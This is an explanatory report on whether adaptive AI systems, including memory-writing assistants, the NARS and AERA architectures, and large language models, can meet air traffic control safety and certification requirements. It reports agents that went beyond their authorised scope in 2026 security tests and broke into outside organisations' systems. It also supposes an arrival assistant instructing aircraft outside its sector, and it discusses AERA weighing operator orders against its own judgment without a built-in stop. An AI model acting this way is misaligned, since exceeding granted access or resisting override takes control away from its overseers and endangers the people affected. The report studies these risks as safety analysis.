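A language model can change its behaviour without changing its weights. If a user gives it five abbreviated weather reports with their full versions, it will usually expand a sixth in the same style. This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the examples are in the input. Other systems keep a memory. The software around the model saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the input of later ones, so a note can affect advice months afterwards.

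Suppose a controller tells an assistant, "The approach lights on runway 19 are off tonight for repairs, so ignore the lighting warning." The assistant saves the note "ignore the lighting warning for runway 19". A week later the lights fail, and the assistant suppresses a warning that the controller needs. The system has learned a false rule, even though its weights are the same ones the engineers tested.

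The frozen model's output is a function *f*(*x*, *m*) of the new input *x* and the memory *m*. Tests with an empty memory cover only one value of *m*. With just 20 possible notes, each present or absent, the memory has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible values, even ignoring the notes' wording and order.

Notes have advantages over changed weights. An engineer can read a note, find out when the system saved it and delete it, which is nearly impossible for a fact spread over millions of weights. Adding a note also doesn't damage the skills stored in the weights. But its effect can still be hard to predict, because the model may misinterpret it or apply it to the wrong runway.

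Whether a rule against learning in service covers an assistant that has fixed weights but writes notes for itself depends on whether the rule applies to the model or to the whole assistant. The FAA describes learned AI as static in its operating environment, which is true of the model's weights. But it also distinguishes learned AI from AI that keeps learning by whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in operation, and the assistant as a whole adapts. The second reading better fits the rule's purpose, which is to ensure that the tests done before approval still describe the system in use. The tested version includes examples that the developer places permanently in the input, but not notes that the assistant writes for itself in service.

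The regulators have not settled whether stored notes count as learning. The FAA's definitions don't mention memory, and neither mefby's account of the draft Issue 03 nor 120magl's account of NPA 2025-07 addresses the question. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest, because it covers biased outputs feeding back into a system, which can also happen when an assistant reads its own notes. But the Act does not specify whether saving a note counts as continuing to learn.

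Aviation already has a way to change a system's information without changing its software. Suppliers update aircraft navigation databases, which list runways, routes and radio beacons, every 28 days. They check the data under their own procedures, and engineers have tested that the software works with any entry in the permitted format. An assistant's memory could be handled similarly if each entry consisted of a runway, a type of closure and an expiry time, and a supervisor approved it. Testers could then try the frozen model on the full range of permitted entries, which they can't do when the assistant writes notes in its own words.

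## Do architectures designed for general intelligence meet the requirements?

Bieger and Thórisson gave NARS and AERA almost full marks because both designs contain a mechanism for nearly every requirement. Both are designed on the assumption that a machine will never have enough knowledge, time or memory for its job. They record how well experience supports each thing they have learned, and they decide from moment to moment what to work on. Experiments are needed to show whether these mechanisms work well enough to rely on, and those done so far have been small.

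### How NARS weighs evidence

NARS stores its knowledge as short statements in a formal language called Narsese. *DriftScript* (2026) gives an example that means, roughly, that pressing the switch while the light is on will turn it off. Each statement carries two numbers. If *w*⁺ is the evidence for the statement and *w* is all the evidence, for and against, then, according to Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*,

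*f* = *w*⁺/*w* and *c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*).

The frequency *f* is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The confidence *c* measures how stable the frequency would be if more evidence arrived. The constant *k* is usually 1.

Suppose NARS has a belief that a certain evening flight slows down within a minute of being told to. It has recorded nine such instructions, and the flight responded promptly to eight, so the frequency *f* is 8/9, or 0.89, and the confidence *c* is 9/10, or 0.90. Tonight the flight takes three minutes. The late response lowers *f* to 8/10, or 0.80, but the additional observation raises *c* to 10/11, or 0.91. If NARS had recorded only one earlier response, a prompt one, tonight's delay would have cut *f* from 1 to 0.5.

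Confidence in this sense is not the chance of being right. A controller who read 0.91 as a 91% chance of a prompt response would be too optimistic, because the flight has responded promptly only 80% of the time. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, NARS would assign a confidence of 0.999 to the statement that about half of tosses come up heads, but it still couldn't predict the next toss.

The counts also make well-supported beliefs hard to change. After 1,000 prompt responses, ten slow ones in a row would lower the frequency only to 0.99. This resistance protects a belief against flukes, but a system that relied on the counts alone would be slow to notice that the airline had changed its procedures.

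### Choosing what to work on

NARS combines statements to derive new ones, and there are soon too many possible combinations for any computer to process. A thousand statements form almost 500,000 pairs. NARS therefore gives its statements priorities, works on the most urgent ones and keeps only the most useful in a memory of fixed size. It never finishes reasoning, but it can act on its best conclusion so far. If two aircraft begin to converge while NARS is comparing runway plans for tomorrow, the new information should get a higher priority and be processed at once.

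This helps with urgent events, but it doesn't guarantee that NARS will handle them in time. A procedure for a rare emergency might go unused for years and so appear to be one of the least useful items in memory. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022), which builds on the logic behind NARS, calls its reasoning algorithm "very naive" and says that it has difficulty discarding useless inferences in time. The paper suggests training the reasoner by reinforcement learning. That might improve its choices, but a learned component that people can't read would then select which facts the readable part uses.

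### How AERA predicts and plans

AERA stores its knowledge as small causal models. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a model as a pattern for a cause, a pattern for its effect, and simple equations that connect their values and times. AERA predicts the effect when it observes the cause, and if the effect is a goal, it makes the cause a sub-goal. Models form a chain when the effect in one matches the cause in another.

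An imaginary arrival assistant shows how a chain produces a decision. It handles the two aircraft from the toy version of arrival control, which are due to land in 10 and 10.5 minutes but must land at least a minute apart. One model predicts that the instruction "speed up by 10%" will raise an aircraft's speed from 180 to 198 knots. Another predicts that an aircraft at this distance will land 55 seconds earlier at 198 knots.

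1. AERA predicts that the aircraft will land 30 seconds apart and that its goal will fail.
2. It works backward. The first aircraft must land at least 30 seconds earlier, so it should fly at 198 knots, so AERA should tell it to speed up.
3. It simulates the result before acting. The first aircraft would land after 9 minutes and 5 seconds, leaving a gap of 85 seconds.
4. It checks whether the instruction would spoil a more important goal, such as keeping clear of the aircraft ahead. It finds no conflict, so it issues the instruction and watches what happens.

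AERA measures a model's reliability as *e*⁺/(*e* + 1), where *e* is the number of predictions the model has made and *e*⁺ the number that came true. This equals frequency times confidence in NARS with *k* = 1. If the landing-time model has been right 18 times out of 19, its reliability is 18/20, or 0.90. AERA multiplies the reliabilities along a chain, so if the speed model's reliability is 0.95, the whole plan's is about 0.86. This assumes the two models fail independently, although turbulence could make both fail at once.

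Now suppose that the aircraft meets a strong headwind and lands only 20 seconds earlier. The landing-time model's reliability drops to 18/21, or 0.86. AERA searches its recent inputs for possible causes and might form two new models, one in which the prediction fails in a headwind and another in which it fails after dark. Both are guesses, because AERA treats anything that preceded the failure as a possible cause. Later arrivals should show that darkness makes no difference, and AERA will delete the darkness model once its reliability falls far enough.

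A model with a long record would take a long time to fall out of use after a change, so AERA also calculates a version of the reliability that counts only a fixed amount of evidence and changes faster. A model that falls below a first threshold no longer influences decisions, but AERA keeps testing its predictions in case it becomes useful again.

The table sets these mechanisms against the requirements they address by design.

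| Mechanism | Requirements it addresses | What the design leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence counts in NARS, reliabilities in AERA | Awareness of limits, online learning, few-shot learning | Whether the numbers match results in unfamiliar conditions |
| Priorities for limited time and memory | Handling time, gradual decline under overload | Whether an urgent job always finishes |
| Small, explicit statements and models | Legibility, modularity, verification in small parts | What thousands of them do together |
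| New models after a surprise | Lifelong learning, transfer, robustness | The harm the surprise does before the system learns from it |
| Goals stored separately from the means of reaching them | Adapting to new specifications | Whether the system can reach the new goal safely |

### From recycling interviews to a balancing pole

In AERA's main early demonstration, Nivel and colleagues had a system built on the architecture watch two of its developers talk in a simulated video call, then take the place of either one. In the easier experiment, one person told the other to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. After about two and a half minutes and 17 turns of conversation, the system could play both roles without an error. It had learned, for instance, that "there" goes with a pointing gesture.

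The harder experiment was an interview about recycling cans, bottles and other objects, with a vocabulary of 100 words. After the system had watched for about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, the team again found no errors in the system's performance. The human interviewers had sometimes interrupted when time was running out. When a person deliberately gave long answers at the start, which the system had never seen, it predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted too.

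Nivel and colleagues compared the system with people but not with any other learning program, and the people who talked to it had helped to build it. The recorded conversations lasted tens of minutes. At the pace of the interviews the system had watched, half an hour contains about 200 turns. Even 200 independent turns without an error are compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which is far too high for keeping aircraft apart, though harmless in a conversation about recycling.

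Later tests used OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS built for practical use. *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) compared ONA with four reinforcement learners on a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Once a program had learned this, the researchers reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the cart right, and later switched them back.

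All five programs did much worse as soon as the controls were reversed. According to the paper's abstract, only ONA performed about as well at the end as at the beginning. But the discussion reports that two of the reinforcement learners reached the required standard faster after every change. The two statements may refer to different measures, but they leave ONA's advantage in doubt. ONA also had only five runs, while most of the others had 30, because the researchers considered its behaviour deterministic. They gave it simplified inputs and, unlike the others, the option of not pushing at all.

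For safety, the sudden drop matters more than the recovery, because an aircraft, unlike a pole, can't fall hundreds of times while a program relearns the controls. ONA's design is marked as robust to change, but in this test it adapted only after failing.

Beikmohammadi and Magnusson of Stockholm University ran the closest thing to an independent test of ONA, although one of its developers advised them and proofread the paper. They compared ONA with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table rating each action in each situation. They ran each program ten times on each of seven small tasks, for 100,000 steps per run. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and steering a bird between pipes, while ONA did better at crossing a frozen lake, including slippery versions in which a move went in the intended direction only a third of the time.

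That is a respectable result for a program that received feedback only on whether it had finished the task, while Q-learning received every reward along the way. ONA also needed less tuning. But table-based Q-learning dates from around 1990, so the comparison can't show how ONA would do against modern learning systems on a task as large as arrival control.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on making NARS easier to use. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) turns reasoning problems written in English into Narsese programs and runs them in ONA. Its benchmark includes only problems for which ONA's answer matches the known answer. This guarantees that every program works, but it removes every problem that ONA gets wrong. The benchmark can therefore test how well another system translates English into Narsese, but not how often ONA reasons correctly.

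*DriftScript* offers a simpler programming language because Narsese is difficult for newcomers and cumbersome for larger programs. A controller would still need training or a translation to read what NARS has learned.

None of these experiments with NARS or AERA involved air traffic control. They show that the mechanisms can work on small problems, but give no failure rate for the job that Bieger and Thórisson analysed.

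### What the builders say to their critics

In the AERA experiments, other software handled perception. Motion sensors tracked the speakers' heads and arms, so AERA did not have to find hands in images. Microsoft's speech recogniser supplied the words, but it made so many mistakes that the team restricted its output to the 100 permitted words.

Nivel and colleagues defend this arrangement. They regard perception as a well-defined job that a specialised tool will always do more efficiently, and they want AERA to learn how its sensors behave so that it can recognise when one fails. This design is sensible, but it means that AERA's scores don't cover perception, which is the hardest part of a runway detector to assure.

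Nivel and colleagues respond to the small scale of their experiments by arguing that nothing in how AERA represents knowledge is specific to conversation, so the system should apply to a vast number of other tasks. The format may well carry over, but the team's figures raise doubts about how long learning would take. Observation time grew almost 500-fold between the first experiment, which used about a dozen words, and the second, which used 100. The team attributes the increase to the number of ways words can combine. The same problem could arise in aviation, where aircraft, winds and instructions also combine in many ways.

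AERA also learned only when something unexpected happened, and only from what it could observe. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of systems that build up their own knowledge, likewise notes that the first version relied on observation. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA has difficulty with hidden causes. For example, if a pilot misheard an instruction, the radar would show only that the aircraft didn't turn. The team was working on ways for AERA to run its own experiments, which would help in a simulator but would need strict limits around real aircraft.

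A harder objection is that AERA rewrites itself as it runs. Its builders reply that it changes only in small steps. A new model normally starts with a lower reliability rating than established ones, so it has little influence until experience supports it, and AERA removes a model only after experience has provided evidence against it. The system can't rewrite the part that manages its basic goals. The builders contrast this approach with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may change its own program only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody has built one, partly because such proofs are hard to find.

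These limits make a sudden, wholesale change less likely, but they rely on trial and error. In an unfamiliar situation there may be no established model to outweigh a new one. AERA may also drop a bad model only after it has caused a bad result, which in air traffic control could mean two aircraft too close together. The system would therefore have to make such mistakes in a simulator, and its developers would have to show that the simulator resembles real traffic. Nivel and colleagues also warn that poor or deceptive inputs would make the rewrites useless.

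Two of AERA's founding principles also conflict with aviation practice. Its builders limit it to missions that do not require strict determinism. In conventional real-time control, engineers prove in advance that every task will run on schedule, whereas AERA may delay or cancel tasks that seem less valuable. The builders still expect it to reach its goals consistently, even if it takes a different route each time. But an accident investigator would have trouble reproducing a decision, because it depends on everything in memory and on how busy the computer was.

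The other principle is that nobody outside the system controls it directly. An operator can give AERA instructions, but it weighs them against its own knowledge, as a person would. A controller needs an assistant to stop when ordered to, and European law on high-risk AI requires that people be able to override such systems. Engineers could add a separate switch that cuts AERA off from the radio, but the architecture itself would not provide that protection.

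AERA records each prediction with the model and input that produced it, so an investigator could search the record for one wrong altitude. But its builders expect a working system to contain thousands of models, so the record is likely to grow too long for a controller to follow, as it can in NARS.

### Adding a neural network for perception

If NARS and AERA need a separate component for vision, a neural network is the obvious candidate. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) describes such a combination and claims the first use of NARS for real-time visual reasoning. In *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022), object detectors and a driving simulator supply NARS with data about what is on the road. NARS combines this data with background knowledge to warn the driver of danger, and it can show which steps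 led to the warning.

NARS's reasoning can't correct faulty perception, and neither can the readable program that relies on a network to find the runway's edges. If the detector misses a lorry, NARS's record of its steps will still appear correct.

Connecting the detector to NARS can also make an error look better supported than it is. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second and the detector mistakes a new kind of scooter for a bicycle in all of them. If NARS counts each picture as a separate piece of evidence, its confidence after one second is 30/31, or 0.97. But all 30 errors share one cause, so together they should count for little more than one piece of evidence. Engineers have to decide how much evidence each detection is worth, and a bad choice would undermine the system's awareness of its limits, which the evidence counts are meant to provide.

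*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system, in which neural networks propose actions, a program with fixed rules checks each important action against hard limits, and an established physical calculation determines the final decision. The paper argues that a learned model's confidence can't replace these checks, because it is unreliable in the same cases as the model.

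The published results for GURU come from the company that built it, and most are from engineering simulations and space tracking, not from control of a vehicle with people on board. In one task, GURU set up simulations of air flowing around aircraft shapes it had not seen before. The share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 attempts. When the developers removed the symbolic rules, GURU did 13 percentage points worse at capturing the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface. This is evidence that explicit rules can improve a learned system's work, but it doesn't show how often they would stop a dangerous action.

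GURU combines the flexibility of neural networks with the readability of rules, but to do so it gives up learning in the part that makes decisions. Its developers train, validate and register each new component before adding it to the system. An assistant built this way could not use a lesson from tonight's slow flight until someone had checked it, whereas NARS would revise its belief before the aircraft landed.

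## Do large pretrained models meet the requirements?

When Bieger and Thórisson assessed deep networks in 2018, changing what a network did usually meant retraining it. Today a user can give a large language model a new task, example or rule in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Vision-language models also accept pictures, and robot models turn pictures and instructions into movements. These models therefore at least partly meet several requirements that earlier networks failed, but trials in air traffic control show that they often follow instructions unreliably.

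### Learning from an example or an instruction

One example can teach a language model how air traffic controllers talk without teaching it which instruction to give. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as the controller for a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay. It gave each model the pilot's 36 real transmissions in turn and compared the model's replies with those of the real controllers. Adding the transcript of a different flight to the prompt made eight models' replies more like the real ones, but grades from another model, GPT-5.5, showed no significant improvement.

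Robot models need more examples. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model could learn a new task from as few as 50 demonstrations. That is very few for a neural network, but far too many for a controller who wants to correct a mistake only once.

In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) used language models to write air traffic scenarios for training controllers. Their initial findings suggest that the models can correct a flawed scenario after simple written feedback.

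Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to teach their models in a similar way, with worse results. A pilot reviewed the models' replies, and the researchers turned the mistakes into written rules and counterexamples. Prompts with these rules generally did worse than shorter ones. The longest prompt, deliberately overloaded, made the replies about a third less similar to those of real controllers.

With that prompt, models often defaulted to "Roger". One model gave this answer three times in a row and failed to end radar service and hand the aircraft over to Hayward. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controllers' words, it responded correctly at the same point. A model's own replies become part of its input, so one bad reply makes the next more likely. So a controller who keeps adding corrections to a prompt can't assume that each one leaves the rest of the model's behaviour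 intact.

### Many tasks with one model

Pretrained models clearly handle many tasks better than older networks. Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, connected language models to an air traffic simulator through functions that looked up aircraft, checked for conflicts and sent commands. In one version, the same model acted as planner, executor and checker, with a different prompt for each role. Dividing the work this way raised the number of conflicts Llama 3 resolved from 62 to 115 out of 120.

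The evidence for transfer is weaker. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested whether a model with extra training in mathematics could decide if a drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The model chose the right action 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing, although some of its answers may not have named an action. After training on examples of the task, it was right 88% of the time.

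*Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* (Xue, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible benefit from pretraining. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to steer an aircraft past others in about 18,000 practice runs, while a much smaller network trained from scratch needed about 100,000. But the two also differed in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. GPT-2 got worse when training continued beyond 20,000 runs.

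Language models can handle a varying number of aircraft because a prompt can list them all. The list must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which was about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for Llama 3. Performance can suffer before the list reaches that limit. Andriuškevičius and Sun found that models succeeded less often when more aircraft were involved, even though no conflict had more than four. Sharifi and colleagues gave each drone's model information about only the two nearest aircraft ahead, so a third could not affect its decision.

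Users can also extend what a system does without retraining it. Andriuškevičius and Sun stored descriptions of past conflicts and the commands that had helped, and let the model search them when a similar conflict arose. When Llama worked alone, this raised its score from 62 to 91. But Llama's descriptions were often inaccurate, so the researchers kept only those written by GPT-4o.

A developer can switch off some functions by removing the model's access to them. Without the function that sends commands, for instance, the simulator's agent could still find conflicts and suggest solutions, but could not instruct an aircraft. This modularity is useful, but it comes from the software around the model. A developer can't switch off a skill stored in the weights this way, and the model might not follow an instruction not to use it.

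### Reacting in time

Models can reason about time in words and still act at the wrong moment. In the simulator, agents had trouble deciding whether to intervene or keep watching. Sometimes the planner produced a workable solution, but the checker replaced it before it could take effect.

Models also take time to answer. Ghazanfari and colleagues measured typical delays of 0.26 to 1.74 seconds per reply, which may be tolerable for routine radio calls. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested six models on traffic at airports without controllers, and the slowest took about 7.5 seconds per scenario. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other at 180 knots each would get three quarters of a nautical mile closer.

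Delays also grow with traffic. Sharifi and colleagues' model needed about 0.2 seconds per drone, so a computer handling 30 drones one after another would take 6 seconds. In that time, two of the faster drones approaching head-on at top speed would close the gap between them by about 540 metres, more than half the distance at which they can detect each other. Faster computers would help, but longer prompts and written reasoning would offset some of the gain.

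A language model does nothing between calls, so engineers must also decide how often to call it and what may interrupt it. An ordinary scheduling program can handle the calls and interruptions, and its timing is much easier to test than the model's judgement about when to act.

### When the minimum changes from 3 miles to 5

If a controller tells a language model that the minimum lateral separation is now 5 nautical miles instead of 3, the model can adjust from that one sentence. This is close to what Bieger and Thórisson meant by adapting to a changed specification.

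It is harder to test whether the model applies the new figure. Aircraft 12 miles apart satisfy both the old and new rules, and aircraft 2 miles apart break both, so only pairs between 3 and 5 miles apart show which rule the model is applying. If these pairs make up 1% of the test cases, a model that still uses the old figure can score 99%. Testers should therefore concentrate on them.

Andriuškevičius and Sun saw a model break a rule of this kind. Their prompt included instructions for vertical separation, but the Llama agent often chose altitudes too close to those of other aircraft. In one case it sent an aircraft to 22,800 feet when two others were at 22,500 and about 23,000 feet, although the usual minimum vertical separation is 1,000 feet.

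Even a model that almost always obeys can be unsafe over many decisions. If it applies the 5-mile rule correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance that 1,000 independent decisions are all correct is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

There would then be about a 63% chance of at least one wrong decision. For a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 right, the model could make only about one mistake per 100,000 decisions.

Real mistakes may not be independent. If they cluster, like the repeated "Roger" replies, more days will have none, but a controller may face several at once. It is therefore safer to have an ordinary program check the minimum, stored as a setting, as well as telling the model about it.

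### Trials in simulated air traffic

Four of these studies tested models on a controller's decisions or radio calls. None let a model direct real aircraft.

| Trial | Task | Baseline | Result | Delay | Who was in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andriuškevičius and Sun | Resolve 120 conflicts among two to four aircraft | Every conflict ends in a collision if nobody acts | GPT-4o failed in 8, or in 1 with stored past cases | No figure | The model, in simulation |
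| Sharifi and colleagues | Control the speed of drones on crossing and merging routes | Untrained model: 5–20% of its drones avoided near-collisions | Trained model: 52–77% | About 0.2 s per drone | The model, in simulation |
| Xue and colleagues | Steer one aircraft past five others | Small trained network: 96.1% success | Trained GPT-2: 94.8% | No figure | The model, in simulation |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | Reply to a pilot on a recorded flight | Real controllers' replies | Correctness about 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.26–1.74 s per reply | Nobody acted on the replies |

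GPT-4o failed in only one of 120 cases, even though the conflicts were imminent and would be very hard for a person to resolve. But even if the cases were representative, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%. Without the stored cases, GPT-4o failed eight times, and four of those failures were collisions. A good controller would prevent most such emergencies from developing, so the trial doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

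The other two simulations show why the baseline matters. GPT-2 succeeded 65.9% of the time before training, but this is little evidence of existing skill because an untrained network acting essentially at random succeeded 64.3% of the time. According to the paper's results table, GPT-2 reached 94.8% after training, slightly below the small network's 96.1%, even though its training adjusted more than 7 million parameters and the small network had only 12,000. The paper's abstract attributes the 96.1% to GPT-2.

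Sharifi and colleagues trained their language model on more than 38,000 decisions made by a program with readable if-then rules. The model learned to imitate those rules imperfectly, and it needs more computation than the program and is harder to inspect. It might eventually handle situations that the rules don't cover, but the researchers left a comparison with established rule-based methods to future work. Neither trial gives a safety reason to prefer a language model for a single well-defined task.

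The models Ghazanfari and colleagues tested handled call signs well, scoring about 4.1, but were much worse at choosing the correct instruction. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert graded 180 replies about a point higher than GPT-5.5, the model used as a grader, but also gave correctness the lowest scores. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores, which probably brought the two sets of grades closer. The results also overstate the models' performance, because GPT-5.5 graded only the replies that most resembled the real controllers'.

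This combination of strengths is dangerous because fluent speech can make a listener less suspicious. A pilot might question a garbled instruction but accept a wrong one delivered in perfect phraseology. The recorded pilot could not question instructions, so the trial doesn't show how often a pilot would have caught the mistakes in conversation.

### Driving and medicine

Vision-language models could help a car deal with situations that are rare in driving data. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) tested 12 such models on questions about driving scenes. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or clues in the question, even when the picture was degraded or missing. For example, a model may do well on a test by guessing that a traffic light is visible at a junction, because that guess is usually right. Testers can expose this by removing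 the light from the picture and asking again.

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) goes further by planning the car's path as well as describing the scene. It improved planning accuracy by up to 12% on difficult cases compared with a model that only predicted paths, and had a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. A car at 65 mph travels about 3 metres in that time, so delay is no longer the obvious obstacle. But planning accuracy measures how closely a planned path matches a recorded one, so a regulator can't use it to determine how often the car would crash.

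In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool based on a language model checked clinicians' notes and decisions and warned them of possible errors, but the clinicians stayed in charge. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

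The tool used an OpenAI model and OpenAI took part in the study, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the result shows that an unreliable model can make care safer when it acts as a second reader. If it misses an error, the clinician is usually no worse off than without it, though a false warning can mislead. A model that gave treatment itself would lack this protection.

### Reliability over longer tasks

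A model that can finish a long task half the time may be reliable only on much shorter ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon, and its 80% horizon is usually several times shorter. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task's length, *h* the 50% horizon and β how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

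Suppose a model completes 50% of ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, which makes β about 0.86. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 3 minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of about 12 seconds. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and extrapolating this far from the data is unreliable. But the example shows why rapid growth in the 50% horizon is weak evidence that a model is ready for a job in which one failure can kill someone.

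Results can also vary between runs, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran each set-up three times and found that average scores hardly changed. The ranking of models is therefore dependable, but an average over a whole flight can stay the same while individual instructions change. Sharifi and colleagues' trained model got an average of 77% of its drones through the easiest scenario, but the standard deviation over ten runs was 29 percentage points. Traffic also differed between runs, so the model's randomness was not the only cause.

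Removing the randomness would make tests easier to repeat, but the model could still respond differently to a small change in wording. Sharifi and colleagues found that prompts formatted differently from the training examples could make their model partly revert to its old behaviour. Testers therefore need to vary the wording as well as repeat the same prompt.

Agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks, can do things that nobody asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged several incidents in 2026 in which their agents went beyond their authorised scope during security tests and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The incidents involved hacking tasks, not air traffic, so they don't show how often agents would do this in other work. They show that an agent isn't guaranteed to stay within a boundary just because someone has described it or believes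 the test environment is sealed.

An arrival assistant might similarly solve a spacing problem by instructing an aircraft in a neighbouring sector. The spacing would look good, but the instruction would invalidate the neighbouring controller's plan. Developers can forbid this in the prompt, but it is more reliable to give the assistant no means of contacting aircraft outside its sector.

### What proponents and sceptics conclude

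Researchers who build these systems are optimistic, but most propose far more limited uses than replacing controllers. Andriuškevičius and Sun think the systems could lead to automation that can explain itself in ordinary language. Xue and colleagues intend their agents for simulation, for training, and for testing how people and machines work together. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that language models can supplement established methods for keeping aircraft apart but can't yet replace them.

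Ghazanfari and colleagues would keep current models outside the control loop and use them to draft routine transmissions, support training simulators or screen recordings. Midwest Air Traffic Control Service similarly plans to use a model made for aviation to search radio transcripts, investigate incidents and develop training scenarios, according to AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*. In Ryan's *Duffy* (2026), the US transport secretary also says that AI will enter the national airspace gradually and under human oversight. Oversight works better if the people responsible for it have helped to test the tool. However, the controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in designing or testing SMART, the FAA's new routing tool (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

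Missing information may explain some of the poor results, but live data alone is not enough. Ghazanfari and colleagues' models had no live traffic, aircraft paths or current weather, and the researchers believe that supplying these would help more than better prompts. They are probably right, since nobody can choose a safe altitude without knowing where the other aircraft are. Andriuškevičius and Sun's agents, though, could look up every aircraft's position and still caused collisions. Newer models may do better with the same data, and the trials don't cover the strongest models now available.

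Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very high confidence in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, which better scores would not provide. They consider such understanding infeasible for current machine learning and would put as little trust in the model as possible. They welcome work that makes models more reliable, but point out that improved reliability does not by itself justify a claim that failures will stay below a stated limit.

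The trials support the sceptics on decisions that keep aircraft apart, since nobody has come close to showing that a model meets the required failure rate. The case for excluding pretrained models from all safety-related work is much weaker. In Nairobi, a fallible model reduced errors because clinicians made the decisions and could ignore its warnings. A model assisting an air traffic controller could help in the same way if it pointed out possible mistakes and the controller had time to check them.

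## How much evidence is enough, and can a simpler safeguard reduce it?

The most direct way to show that a system fails rarely enough is to run it and count the failures. For safety-critical systems, this takes so long that engineers often add a simple safeguard and set a less strict reliability target for the complicated part.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is

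e^(−λ*n*).

If λ is 3/*n*, this comes to e⁻³, or about 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to get through the test. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to aviation's severity classes.

| Severity class | Tolerated failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system | Time for 1,000 copies |
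| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* set out this problem for software in 1993. A program can have a failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably and some of them trigger a mistake. If a fraction *p* of inputs trigger a mistake and *K* inputs arrive each hour, the chance of running for *t* hours without failure is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very close to e^(−*Kpt*). The same reasoning applies to a frozen neural network. At ten inputs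 a second, a limit of one failure per billion hours allows only one bad input in about 36 trillion.

One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program, so strictly speaking the test count starts again at zero.

Engineers could instead extrapolate from how fast the program improves as they remove faults. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the trend reached the required level, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that needed almost 12 times as much testing to increase its average time to failure 3.7-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third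 of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The target of at most one failure per billion hours is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### What prior evidence can add

The 3/*n* rule uses only the test result. Engineers usually know more than that, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they believed before the test with what they saw in it. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing else about the system. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another *t* hours at

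*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. The observer can be 95% sure only of the next 53.

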